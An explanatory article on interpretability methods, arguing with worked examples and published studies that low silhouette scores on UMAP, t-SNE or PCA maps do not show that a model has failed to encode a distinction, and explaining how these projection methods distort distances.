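# UMAP plots and silhouette scores as tests of what a model has encoded

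## Judging a model's representation by a plot and a score

Neural networks turn every input into numbers, and researchers study those numbers to find out what a network has learned. They may want to know, for example, whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones internally, whatever it writes in its answers. A common method is to reduce the numbers to a two-dimensional scatter plot, colour each point by its label and compute a score for how well the colours separate. If the colours mix and the score is low, the model may still have encoded the distinction, because concluding that it hasn't requires several assumptions, each of which can be false.

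### Basic terms

A language model splits a text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. A representation is a model's internal vector for one input, such as the vector for the last token of a sentence after layer 16. Papers also use the terms hidden state, latent state, activation and embedding for much the same thing. In one version of the LLaMA language model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so every input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The full space is this original space, before any reduction in dimensions.

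A map is a two-dimensional picture of the representations. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes a map by keeping the directions along which the points vary most. The other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its neighbours in the full space. UMAP is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different pictures. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post that maps the internal representations of two language models, shows six UMAP runs for LLaMA. The pattern of interest appeared in all six, but in three, a few stray points squeezed most of the others into a smaller area.

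A class is a group of inputs that share an externally assigned label, such as "true statement". A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to other points, whatever their labels. One class can be spread over several clusters, and two classes can share a cluster.

The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from -1 to 1. Tight groups that lie far apart score close to 1, and overlapping groups score around 0 or below. The statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed it in 1987 as a way to check clusters. Researchers who study representations usually group the points by class label instead, and those groups may not form clusters.

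A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict the label from a model's representations, without changing the model. The probe looks for a flat boundary with one class on each side, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in the full space. The classes are linearly separable if such a boundary divides them with few or no errors. The label is decodable if the probe does well on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it.

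### The usual procedure

The researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through the model and saves one representation per input, often the one for the last token. A projection method then reduces the saved vectors to two dimensions. The researcher colours the points by class, computes a silhouette score and compares layers or models. For example, *COPRA* (2026), a study of how AI models detect unusual events in video, takes the last-layer vector for the final input token, projects it with t-SNE and computes the silhouette score on the two-dimensional coordinates.

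Some researchers calculate the silhouette score in more dimensions than they plot. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) draws its maps in two dimensions but calculates the score on a 30-dimensional UMAP projection to keep more of the original information. Others calculate it in the full space. The distances between points differ across these spaces, so a score of 0.1 on a map does not mean the same thing as 0.1 in the full space.

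Marinescu and colleagues wanted to find where five language models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. For these topics, they identified the layers where the silhouette score rose fastest and combined the result with three other methods, such as removing a layer and checking how much the answers got worse. Few studies use that many other tests alongside the score.

### A case: personality labels in language models

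*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) is useful because it reports both silhouette scores and probes for the same labels. It studies the Big Five, the broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness. Its inputs were statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one trait. The language model was prompted to read a statement and answer with the name of exactly one trait, so the five traits were the classes.

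The researchers used UMAP to plot the model's representations in two dimensions across its layers, and computed silhouette scores from the distances in the plots. The scores were higher in the shallow-to-middle layers and tended to fall towards the deeper ones, while the average distance between points of the same class generally grew with depth. The researchers thought these results agreed with the plots, where the five traits looked more separate in the early layers and more mixed in the later ones.

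Their probes gave a different result for the deep layers. In every type of model they tested, the traits quickly became decodable in the early layers. They remained decodable through the final layer, and probe accuracy was highest at layer 16.

The two measures agree about the early layers and disagree about the deep ones, though only partly, since probe accuracy also peaks and may not stay level afterwards. A reader who had only the maps could easily have concluded that the model discards the trait as it approaches its answer, which the probes contradict. The researchers avoided this mistake by discussing the falling score only in terms of how the maps look.

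### The inference from a low score

The mistaken reading has three steps:

1. A low silhouette score means that the classes overlap in the map.
2. Overlap in the map means that the classes are mixed in the full space.
3. Mixing in the full space means that the model has not encoded the distinction.

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues come close to making the whole inference from a plot and a score to what a model has encoded. They tested four models that take both images and text on medical questions, then made t-SNE maps of the vectors from each model's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers. Brain scans with and without tumours had an average silhouette score of 0.10, which they described as distinct clustering. Chest X-rays with and without pneumonia scored 0.026, which they took to suggest a "weak encoder-level signal"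 that helps explain the models' failures.

The difference between these numbers is small, and a common rule of thumb calls even a score of 0.25 weak. More importantly, the study's own results show that the pneumonia signal was there for at least one model. MedGemma, a model with medical training, classified 76 of 100 chest X-rays correctly under its best prompt, on a set where half the patients had pneumonia. The prompt was the same for every image, so the information that told the patients apart must have come through the vision encoder. (Under its worst prompt MedGemma got 56 right, which says more about the prompt than about the encoder.)

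The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) suggests the same conclusion. It evaluates MedSigLIP, a related medical image encoder, by comparing each image's vector with the vectors of short text descriptions. The AUC for pneumonia was 0.864. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The encoder and the test differ from those of McLaughlin and colleagues, so the figure is only suggestive.

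Each step of the inference can fail independently. Two classes can have a low silhouette score without overlapping in the map, because the score depends on average distances. Suppose the classes form two parallel bands, each ten times as long as the gap between them. A straight line separates the bands, but points in the same band are, on average, nearly as far from each other as from points in the other band, so the silhouette score is below 0.1.

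Overlap in the map can also be a product of the flattening, just as two sheets of paper held one above the other cast a single shadow. Marinescu and colleagues report a possible example in the language model Gemma3-27B, where the points collapsed together on the UMAP map at layer 20 and spread out again in later layers. Later layers compute their vectors from layer 20's output, so any distinction between the prompts that reappears must have survived layer 20, either in the vectors on the map or in those of other tokens.

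In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether mixing in the full space means that information is missing. They had three language models play 30 different characters in conversations, then tried to identify the character from the representations in two ways. One method used the labels of each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, measuring closeness by the angle between vectors, and the other used a linear probe. They applied both methods to the same vectors and tested them on held-out conversations.

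| Model | Nearest neighbours, AUC | Linear probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.556 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.574 | 0.804 |

For Qwen and Mistral, the neighbours of a point reveal little about which character the model is playing, though the probe still recovers a good deal. Like the silhouette score, the nearest-neighbour method relies on distances between whole vectors, and a distinction that occupies a few directions out of thousands contributes little to such distances. Sun and colleagues found support for this explanation. When they kept only ten directions, chosen with the help of the probe, the nearest-neighbour method improved by 0.10 to 0.14 on every model. When they chose the directions by PCA, it got slightly worse, and no number of PCA directions they tried, from one to 50, improved it.

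The size of the gap depends on the task. For the sentiment of single sentences, the same researchers found a difference of only 0.03 to 0.09 between the probe and the neighbours. In other cases the measures move together. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) examined five language models on multiple-choice science questions and found that the answer emerges between one layer and the next. In the layer before it emerged, silhouette scores in the full space were between -0.02 and 0.04, and answers read out early from that layer were correct 26% to 58% of the time. Both measures rose sharply in the next layer. Low scores did accompany limited information here, though 58% is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

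High scores can mislead too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one cannot reliably infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the original data cluster. The silhouette score is one of the measures of strength it uses. Even real clusters may have little to do with the label. If the true statements in a dataset are short and the false ones long, the points may cluster by length, and the silhouette score for the true/false labels will then be high.

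The type of map matters when researchers use one to support a probe's result. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes that detect false output in two language models with an AUC of about 0.91, along with PCA and t-SNE maps in which the classes are separated. The PCA map is good supporting evidence because its coordinates are weighted sums of the original numbers, so a line between the classes on the map corresponds to a flat boundary in the full space. The t-SNE map is weaker evidence, though the paper cites it as confirmation that the separation is genuine.

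### Clusters, decoding and use

Much of the confusion comes from running together three questions about a model:

- Do the classes form clusters?
- Can a probe decode the class from the representation?
- Does the model use the information when it produces its output?

*HiProbe-VAD* (Cai and Zheng, 2025) treats whether classes form clusters and whether they can be decoded as the same question. It studies how a model that processes video represents normal and abnormal events, using the silhouette score to measure linear separability. The score peaked at layer 20. The two classes mixed on a t-SNE map of the output layer, and Cai and Zheng took this to suggest a potential loss of information relevant to detecting anomalies. The parallel bands described above score below 0.1 even though they are perfectly linearly separable, so the silhouette score can't establish whether that information was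 lost, but a probe trained on the output layer could.

The distinction between decoding and use matters in practice for safety research. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In its PCA maps of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, the two classes are only weakly separated just before the reasoning starts and much more clearly separated just before the answer. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for reasoning that shows no awareness of safety. If a probe could tell the prompts apart at the earlier point, the model would already have the information, and the problem would lie in how the model uses it, which calls for a different remedy than missing information would.

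Even a successful probe does not show that a model uses the decoded feature, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. One way to check is to remove the direction that the probe found and measure how much the model's performance changes.

In a related test, the Big Five researchers raised or lowered the activity of neurons that respond to one trait. At layer 16 this shifted the probe's output towards the chosen trait, with success rates above 0.8 for some traits. The effect on the trait names the model wrote was weaker and often extended to other traits, even when the researchers changed neurons throughout the model. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the written answer. The researchers suggest that other parts of the model compensate for the change. If so, the model may still use the information at layer 16 when nobody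 intervenes.

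## What the silhouette score rewards and penalises

A low silhouette score does not always mean that groups overlap in the map, so the first step of the inference can fail. This can happen even with a few points drawn on paper in visibly separate groups.

### The formula

Each point gets its own value. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its group. Then take the average distance from the point to the members of each other group, and let b be the smallest of these averages. The point's value is

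s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the mean of s over all points. When s is 0, the two averages are equal, and when it is negative, the point is closer, on average, to another group.

Suppose class A has points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and class B has points at 10, 11 and 12. The values for class A are:

| Point | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 | (10 + 11 + 12) / 3 = 11 | (11 − 1.5) / 11 = 0.86 |
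| 1 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | (9 + 10 + 11) / 3 = 10 | (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 | (8 + 9 + 10) / 3 = 9 | (9 − 1.5) / 9 = 0.83 |

Class B is the mirror image of class A, so the silhouette score for all six points is 0.87.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Clustering algorithms such as k-means divide a dataset into a user-chosen number of clusters, *k*, even if the data have no natural clusters. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed the score as a way to notice this and to choose *k*. The user runs the algorithm with several values of *k* and keeps the one with the highest score. If *k* is too low, the algorithm merges clusters that lie apart, which increases *a*. If *k* is too high, it splits a natural cluster into adjacent pieces, which reduces *b*.

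In one of Rousseeuw's examples, Belgian political science students rated how much twelve countries differed from one another. Grouping the countries into two clusters scored 0.28, and grouping them into three scored 0.33, the highest score for any number of clusters. Of the three clusters, one held four Western countries and Egypt, another held Brazil, India and Zaire, and the third held four Communist countries. In another example, 75 points on a plane formed four visible groups, and the score peaked at 0.74 with four clusters.

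Within each example, the points and distances stay the same and only the grouping changes. Rousseeuw recommended the method only for finding "compact and clearly separated clusters". If even the best k gives a low score, he advised considering a description of the data other than clusters, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the data have no structure.

Rousseeuw also warned that high scores can mislead. Seven identical points in one cluster and a distant outlier in another have an average score of 0.88, so a user should look at the scores of individual points before trusting the average.

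### The customary cut-offs

The 1987 paper gives no cut-offs for a good or bad score. The usual ones come from a classification by Leonard Kaufman and Rousseeuw, which the programming tutorial site Baeldung dates to 1990. A score above 0.70 indicates strong structure, and one from 0.51 to 0.70 indicates reasonable structure. Many users add that a score below 0.25 shows no real structure.

The cut-offs vary between papers. *Evaluating performance of health care facilities at meeting HIV-indicator reporting requirements*, a study of Kenyan clinics, also cites Kaufman and Rousseeuw but puts the lowest cut-off at 0.2. *Where are the vulnerable children?*, a study of child health in Queensland, treats scores below 0.2 or above 0.9 as problematic. These cut-offs are conventions, and no calculation links them to how well a classifier could tell the groups apart.

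These thresholds also apply to groups found by a clustering algorithm. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) uses 0.5 as evidence of clustering and 0.7 as strong evidence, and explains that the score reflects what an experimenter would conclude without knowing the true groups. The algorithm looks for compact clusters, which tends to raise the score. Class labels such as "true statement" aren't chosen for compactness, so they don't get this advantage. Even Rousseeuw's three groups of countries, which make good political sense, score well below the threshold for "reasonable".

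Adding dimensions also tends to make the distances between points more alike, which pulls scores towards 0.

### What changes when researchers score representations

Researchers who apply the score to representations usually change Rousseeuw's method by taking the groups from outside labels and by comparing scores across different spaces, such as the layers of a model or the outputs of several models.

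Outside labels can produce groups that a clustering algorithm would be unlikely to choose. Suppose class A has points at 0, 1, 20 and 21 on a line, and class B has points at 10 and 11. The points form three tight pairs. If each pair counts as its own group, the silhouette score is 0.90. With the two class labels, it drops to 0.12 because class B lies between the two halves of class A. A model might produce this pattern if it stored true statements about cities far from true statements about chemistry.

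Elongated classes, such as the parallel bands described earlier, score low for a different reason. Suppose class A has points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0), and class B has points at (0, 3), (4, 3) and (8, 3). The classes form two rows that a horizontal line separates perfectly. The point (0, 0) is 4 and 8 away from the other points in its row, so a = 6. It is 3, 5 and 8.54 away from the points in the other row, so b = 5.51 and s = −0.08. The other three end points have the same score. The two middle points have a = 4 and b = 4.33, so s = 0.08. The score for the whole set is −0.03, which people would usually interpret as complete overlap.

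Curved classes can do the same. Imagine two rings with a common centre, one twice as wide as the other, each made of the same large number of evenly spaced points. A point on the outer ring is closer, on average, to the points on the inner ring than to the others on its own ring, because many of those are on the opposite side. Points on the outer ring therefore score −0.16, points on the inner ring score 0.40, and the overall score is 0.12. No straight line separates the rings, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

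Scores from different spaces are also hard to compare. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the score unchanged, as Rousseeuw noted, but stretching the space in one direction changes it. Dividing the horizontal coordinates of the two rows by four raises the score from −0.03 to 0.59, although the same line still separates the classes. One layer of a model can differ from the next in this way. The later layer would then score higher because its classes are more compact, even though a flat boundary divides them just as easily as before.

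### Evidence from cell biology

Biologists who study single cells have made both changes on a large scale. They measure the activity of many genes in each cell and use an algorithm to turn the measurements into a short vector. Cells processed in different laboratories or taken from different donors form separate batches, and technical differences between batches can hide biological ones. Integration algorithms are designed to remove the batch differences and keep the differences between cell types. Researchers often compare the silhouette scores of these algorithms' outputs to find out which algorithm works best.

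Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, tested whether better integration outputs get better silhouette scores. They began with simulated two-dimensional points labelled by cell type. Researchers in their field rescale this score to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary silhouette score of 0.

In three of the simulations, two cell types were clearly separated and only their spacing and spread varied. Rautenstrauch and Ohler consider these layouts equally good biologically, yet the rescaled scores were 0.86, 0.77 and 0.93. Three other simulations had very different geometries. One had similar cell types, one had strong batch effects and one was a deliberately odd edge case. All three scored 0.65, or 0.30 on the ordinary scale, so a reader could not tell them apart from the score alone.

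Researchers also use the score with batch as the label. They then want the groups to overlap, so they compute 1 − |s|, which is highest when s is 0. This version can mislead because b measures the distance to only the nearest other group, a weakness Rautenstrauch and Ohler call the nearest-cluster issue. Suppose four batches form two pairs, with overlap inside each pair and a wide gap between the pairs. Every point has a nearby partner batch, so a and b are almost equal and the result looks like excellent mixing. In the simulation, the score was 0.98 both when all four batches overlapped and when the pairs were far apart.

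The same weakness can affect language model studies that use more than two classes. If a model keeps medical questions far from legal ones but mixes two medical topics with each other and two legal topics with each other, the silhouette score for the four topics will be close to 0 and will not reflect the separation between medicine and law.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler then used data from real cells. For each dataset, they compared vectors with no integration, weak correction and full integration, which they expected to rank in that order from worst to best. The bone marrow data came from a 2021 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

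| Data | Cells | Score with batch labels | Score with cell-type labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples | 24,704 | Favoured worse integration | Almost the same for none and weak |
| Lung | 584,944 | Expected order, small differences | Similar for weak and full |
| Breast | 51,367 | Reversed order | Expected order |

The full bone marrow dataset of 69,249 cells gave the same results as the four samples. The cell-type score did work on the breast data, where the cell types were well separated and the batch effects were limited. It seems to be most reliable when the classes are already distinct, which makes it a poor tool for deciding whether a faint distinction exists.

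For cell types, Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend running a clustering algorithm and measuring how well its clusters match the labels. Two standard measures are the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on whether pairs of points that share a cluster also share a label, and normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. Both equal 1 for a perfect match, and ARI is around 0 when the match is no better than chance. These measures ranked the outputs as expected.

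For batches, they recommend CiLISI, which checks whether cells of one type have neighbours from a mixture of batches. They pair it with ARI to catch algorithms that remove the differences between cell types along with the batch effects. They also offer BRAS, a corrected version of the silhouette score in which b is the average distance to the cells of all other groups. CiLISI and BRAS both ranked the outputs correctly on every dataset.

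These alternatives are better measures of clustering and mixing, but they don't test whether a boundary separates two classes. On the two rows of points above, k-means with k = 2 puts the two points at one end in one cluster and the other four in the second. Each cluster contains equal numbers from both classes, and the ARI is −0.22, below the 0 expected by chance.

### Noise in a gravitational-wave detector

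The KAGRA detector in Japan, which searches for gravitational waves, picks up short bursts of noise called glitches. Experts had sorted images of these glitches into seven classes by appearance. In *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data*, Kim, Jung and Kwak (2026) tried to recover the classes without giving the algorithms the labels.

The study compared three methods on 2,215 glitches, with 443 held back for testing. The baseline reduced each set of images to 50 numbers with PCA and applied k-means. The second method first passed the images through an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The third, deep embedded clustering (DEC), started from the same autoencoder and adjusted the vectors to make the clusters tighter.

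| Method | Silhouette of the clusters found | ARI with human labels | NMI with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and k-means | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder, PCA and k-means | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| DEC | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

DEC's silhouette score was six times that of the second method, as expected of an algorithm that tightens its own clusters. Its clusters agreed less with the experts' classes by ARI and only slightly more by NMI. Choosing between the two methods by silhouette would have favoured the tighter clusters without ensuring that they matched the experts' classes better.

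Kim and colleagues also computed silhouette values with the experts' labels as the groups, and the averages were close to 0 for all three methods. They observe that low values can occur even when the clusters agree well with the labels, though the agreement here was only partial, with an ARI of at most 0.44. Still, the second method's k-means step used only the vectors, so the vectors must have contained whatever it recovered of the experts' classes, despite a silhouette score near 0.

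By contrast, glitches with no clear shape, which the experts had marked "Not Classified", had the highest silhouette values of any class under all three methods, even though no method gave them their own cluster. The methods either spread them over several clusters or merged them into another one.

### Naming the space and the distance

A silhouette score describes the space in which it was computed. If that space was the UMAP map, the score includes any distortion from the projection. A low score from the full space doesn't measure the map, so it can't support the first step of the inference. Papers often print a map and a score together, and readers will naturally assume that the score was computed on the map.

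Orvati Nia, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) avoid this confusion in *Neighborhood Feature Pooling for Remote Sensing Image Classification* by stating in a figure caption that they computed the silhouette scores in the original feature space. They compare ways of summarising image texture, using photographs of 31 types of ground, and print a score under each t-SNE plot. Their own method scored 0.45, ordinary averaging 0.32 and a method called RADAM 0.30.

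The scores ranked the three methods in the same order as their classification accuracy on that dataset, for all three neural networks in the study. This is fair evidence that the silhouette can be informative for networks trained to recognise the same classes that supply the labels. The size of the differences is harder to interpret. On MobileNetV3, one of the three networks, the accuracies were 76.5%, 76.3% and 75.9%, and these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

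Orvati Nia and colleagues name the space but not the distance, and the choice of distance can matter just as much. The most common choices are Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. For example, if class A consists of (1, 0) and (10, 0), and class B of (0, 1) and (0, 10), the silhouette score with Euclidean distance is −0.05, because the two short vectors are closer to each other than to the long vectors of their own classes. With cosine distance it is 1.00, the highest possible score, because the vectors in each class point in the same direction.

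## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

A silhouette score computed on a map depends on the algorithm that drew the map. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all reduce thousands of numbers per point to two, and their standard forms don't use the class labels. A difference between classes therefore appears on the map only if it is the kind of structure the algorithm preserves.

### PCA

PCA first shifts the data so that their average is zero. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, and then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first. A point's positions along these two directions, called components, become its coordinates on the map. The map omits the point's positions along all other directions.

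Suppose the full space has three dimensions and contains eight points, at the corners of a long, flat box. The first coordinate is 10 or −10, the second is 5 or −5, and the third is 1 or −1. The four points on the top of the box, where the third coordinate is 1, form class A, and the four on the bottom form class B. The variances of the three coordinates are 100, 25 and 1, so PCA keeps the first two and drops the third.

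Every class A point then lands exactly on top of a class B point. The map keeps 99.2% of the variance (125 out of 126) but none of the difference between the classes, although a flat boundary halfway up the box separates them perfectly. The silhouette score doesn't reflect this difference in either space, at −0.25 on the map and −0.22 in the full space.

Researchers can look for a hidden difference of this kind by plotting later components, but a representation with 4,096 dimensions can have thousands of them. Researchers also often run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP. For example, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixel values to 50 components before mapping them. Any class difference in the discarded components would have disappeared before the mapping began.

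### t-SNE

Linear methods such as PCA focus on keeping dissimilar points far apart, as van der Maaten and Hinton explain in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). When the data lie on a curved surface, keeping very similar points close together usually matters more, and they designed t-SNE to do that.

The algorithm begins by turning distances in the full space into probabilities. It centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on each point i and gives every other point j the probability

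p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance, σᵢ is the width of the curve and the sum runs over all points k except i. Close neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get almost none. (A constant added to every squared distance cancels out, a fact that *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* uses in its proofs.)

The user sets the width indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours each point has. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of a point's probabilities in bits. For example, if a point's probabilities are equal for 30 others and zero for the rest, its perplexity is 30. The algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity, so the curves are narrower where the data are dense. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50. t-SNE then combines the two probabilities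 for each pair into p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

The corner of the box at (10, 5, 1), called P here, belongs to class A. At a perplexity of about 2, t-SNE links P mostly to class B. The class B point directly below P gets 78% of P's probability, P's nearest neighbour in class A gets only 11%, and another class B point gets nearly all the rest.

The next step is to define similarities on the map:

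q(i,j) = (1 + D(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + D(k,l)²)⁻¹

Here D is the distance on the map, and the sum covers all pairs of points. The curve 1/(1 + D²) has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. At a distance of 3, it is 0.1, while exp(−D²) is about 0.0001. A flat map has too little space for all the points at a moderate distance, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. For example, 11 points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in two dimensions. The heavy tail lets t-SNE place moderately distant points further out without much penalty.

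The algorithm then moves the map points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the map similarities match the original probabilities:

loss = Σ p(i,j) log(p(i,j) / q(i,j))

Placing two close neighbours far apart on the map adds a lot to this loss, while placing two distant points close together adds little. A map can therefore have a fairly low loss even if some of the points that overlap on it are far apart in the full space.

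The loss makes neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. Modern programs usually multiply the attraction by 12 for the first 250 steps, which helps similar points gather into clusters. This is called early exaggeration. The programs also compute attraction only between each point and its nearest neighbours, typically three times as many as the perplexity. Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian probabilities with equal weights for links between 15 nearest neighbours and got almost the same map of the digits. This suggests that which points are neighbours matters much more than their exact distances.

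### UMAP

Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville based UMAP on ideas from topology, but their paper, *UMAP* (2018), also describes it more simply as building a graph and then drawing it.

To build the graph, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of every point, where k is a setting called n_neighbors. It links the point to each of them with a weight between 0 and 1:

w(i→j) = exp(−(d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

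The distance from point i to its nearest neighbour is ρᵢ, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the point's k weights add up to log₂ k. The two directions of a link can have different weights, u and v, which UMAP combines into u + v − uv. The paper calls the result a fuzzy graph because a link can be partly present.

With k = 3, P's neighbours are the other three corners at the same end of the box:

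| Neighbour of P | Class | Distance | Weight from P | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, −1) | B | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (10, −5, 1) | A | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| (10, −5, −1) | B | 10.2 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

No link joins the two ends of the box, so the graph consists of two separate groups of four points, each with two from class A and two from class B. A good drawing of it would show two clusters, with the classes mixed in both.

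To draw the graph, UMAP starts from an initial layout and repeatedly picks links, choosing those with higher weights more often. It pulls the two ends of each chosen link together, then picks other points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them. This is called negative sampling, and it avoids calculating the repulsion between every pair of points. The steps gradually shrink to zero as the program runs.

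The UMAP paper presents this procedure as a way to minimise a cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

In this formula, w is the weight of a link and v is the similarity of its two ends on the map. As the ends move apart, v falls from 1 towards 0. The loss is lowest when every v equals its w, so UMAP ought to reproduce the fuzzy weights.

### The loss that UMAP really minimises

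Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that the program minimises something else. Negative sampling gives the attraction its intended strength but makes the repulsion far too weak. In the published loss, the repulsion between two unlinked points has a weight of 1. In the program, its average weight is

r = (dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n

where dᵢ is the total weight of point i's links, usually close to log₂ k, and m is the number of random points per pull. With 10,000 points and the default settings, r is about 0.002. In a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, Damrich and Hamprecht found that the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the real one never exceeded 0.0043.

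They then worked out which map similarities would minimise the real loss. For a link of weight w, the target is w / (w + r). If r is 0.002, a link of weight 0.5 has a target of 0.996, and a link of weight 0.1 has a target of 0.98. Points with no link have a target of 0. UMAP therefore draws nearly all linked points as close together as it can, and the weights make little difference.

Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by reversing the weights in the worm data, so that each point had its strongest link to the furthest neighbour on its list. The resulting map was similar to the original and, they thought, perhaps better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points that formed a ring in two dimensions, with the correct picture as the starting layout. The data needed no reduction, but UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. The published loss for this result was about 70,000, compared with about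 63,000 for points scattered infinitely far apart, so UMAP can't have been minimising that loss.

Distances within a cluster on a UMAP map are a poor guide to distances in the full space, and this affects silhouette scores computed on the map. Suppose two clusters match the two classes, with an average distance of 4 within each cluster and 10 between them. The score is 0.6. If the layout halves the size of both clusters without moving their centres, the score rises to about 0.8, although the representations haven't changed.

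### What later work has added

Böhm and colleagues had already suggested that negative sampling weakens the repulsion, and found that UMAP maps look much like t-SNE maps with the attraction multiplied by about four throughout. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues explained the resemblance mathematically in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022). t-SNE divides its map similarities by their sum, which is usually between 50 and 100 times the number of points. Negative sampling in effect replaces this sum with a fixed number, which for the 70,000 digits is about 7,000 times the number of points. Linked points have to move much closer together to compensate, which makes UMAP's clusters more compact. By varying the fixed number, Damrich and colleagues produced a range of maps from the same data, including maps that closely resembled those of t-SNE and UMAP.

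Islam and Fleischer (2025) showed in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* that when two linked points are already close, a full-sized pull from UMAP's attraction makes them overshoot and end up further apart. UMAP avoids fuzzy clusters only because its steps shrink over time. On the digits, the average map distance between neighbours was 0.56 with shrinking steps and 1.71 with constant ones. Islam and Fleischer also found that attraction mainly determines whether clusters form, while repulsion mainly determines how compact and how far apart they are.

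*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (Yang, 2026) connects UMAP to spectral clustering, an older family of methods that calculate coordinates directly from a graph so that strongly linked points get similar values. Yang proves that UMAP's attraction has the same form as spectral clustering if the map similarity is a Gaussian, and approximately the same form for a simplified version of the usual similarity when linked points are close together. The title somewhat overstates the result, because the proof leaves the repulsion as a separate term and starts from the published loss. The result still helps explain why the graph and the starting layout influence the final map so much.

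### How the settings change the picture and the score

Perplexity in t-SNE and n_neighbors in UMAP control how many of each point's neighbours the method takes into account. Low values bring out fine detail and high values the overall arrangement, as explained in the UMAP paper and in *Preserving global structure*, a guide to the popular t-SNE program openTSNE. If n_neighbors is too low, the graph can break into many small pieces. McInnes and colleagues demonstrated this with random points that filled a cube evenly, where low settings made UMAP draw structure that came only from random variation in the sample. A class that breaks into scattered pieces on the map will tend to have a low silhouette score there, even if it is a single group in the full space.

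The min_dist setting controls how tightly UMAP can pack points on the map. It has no effect on the graph, and McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". It still affects the silhouette score, because spreading out the points in a cluster increases their average distance from one another. The effect may be small at the low end of the range. Islam and Fleischer saw little change in how compact the clusters were when they reduced min_dist from 0.1 to 0.0001.

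The starting layout can greatly affect how well a map preserves the overall arrangement of the data. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman gave t-SNE and UMAP the same kinds of start and found that the two did equally badly from random positions and equally well from a layout calculated from the data. Some biologists had credited UMAP with preserving the overall arrangement better, but in their comparison the t-SNE programs started from random positions, while UMAP started from a spectral layout calculated from its graph.

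Islam and Fleischer measured the effect on silhouette scores. They ran UMAP 100 times on each dataset from a PCA layout and 100 times from random positions, with these average scores and standard deviations:

| Dataset | PCA start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.18 ± 0.00 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |
| Gene activity in cells (Macosko) | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.06 |
| Gene activity in cells (Shekhar) | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |
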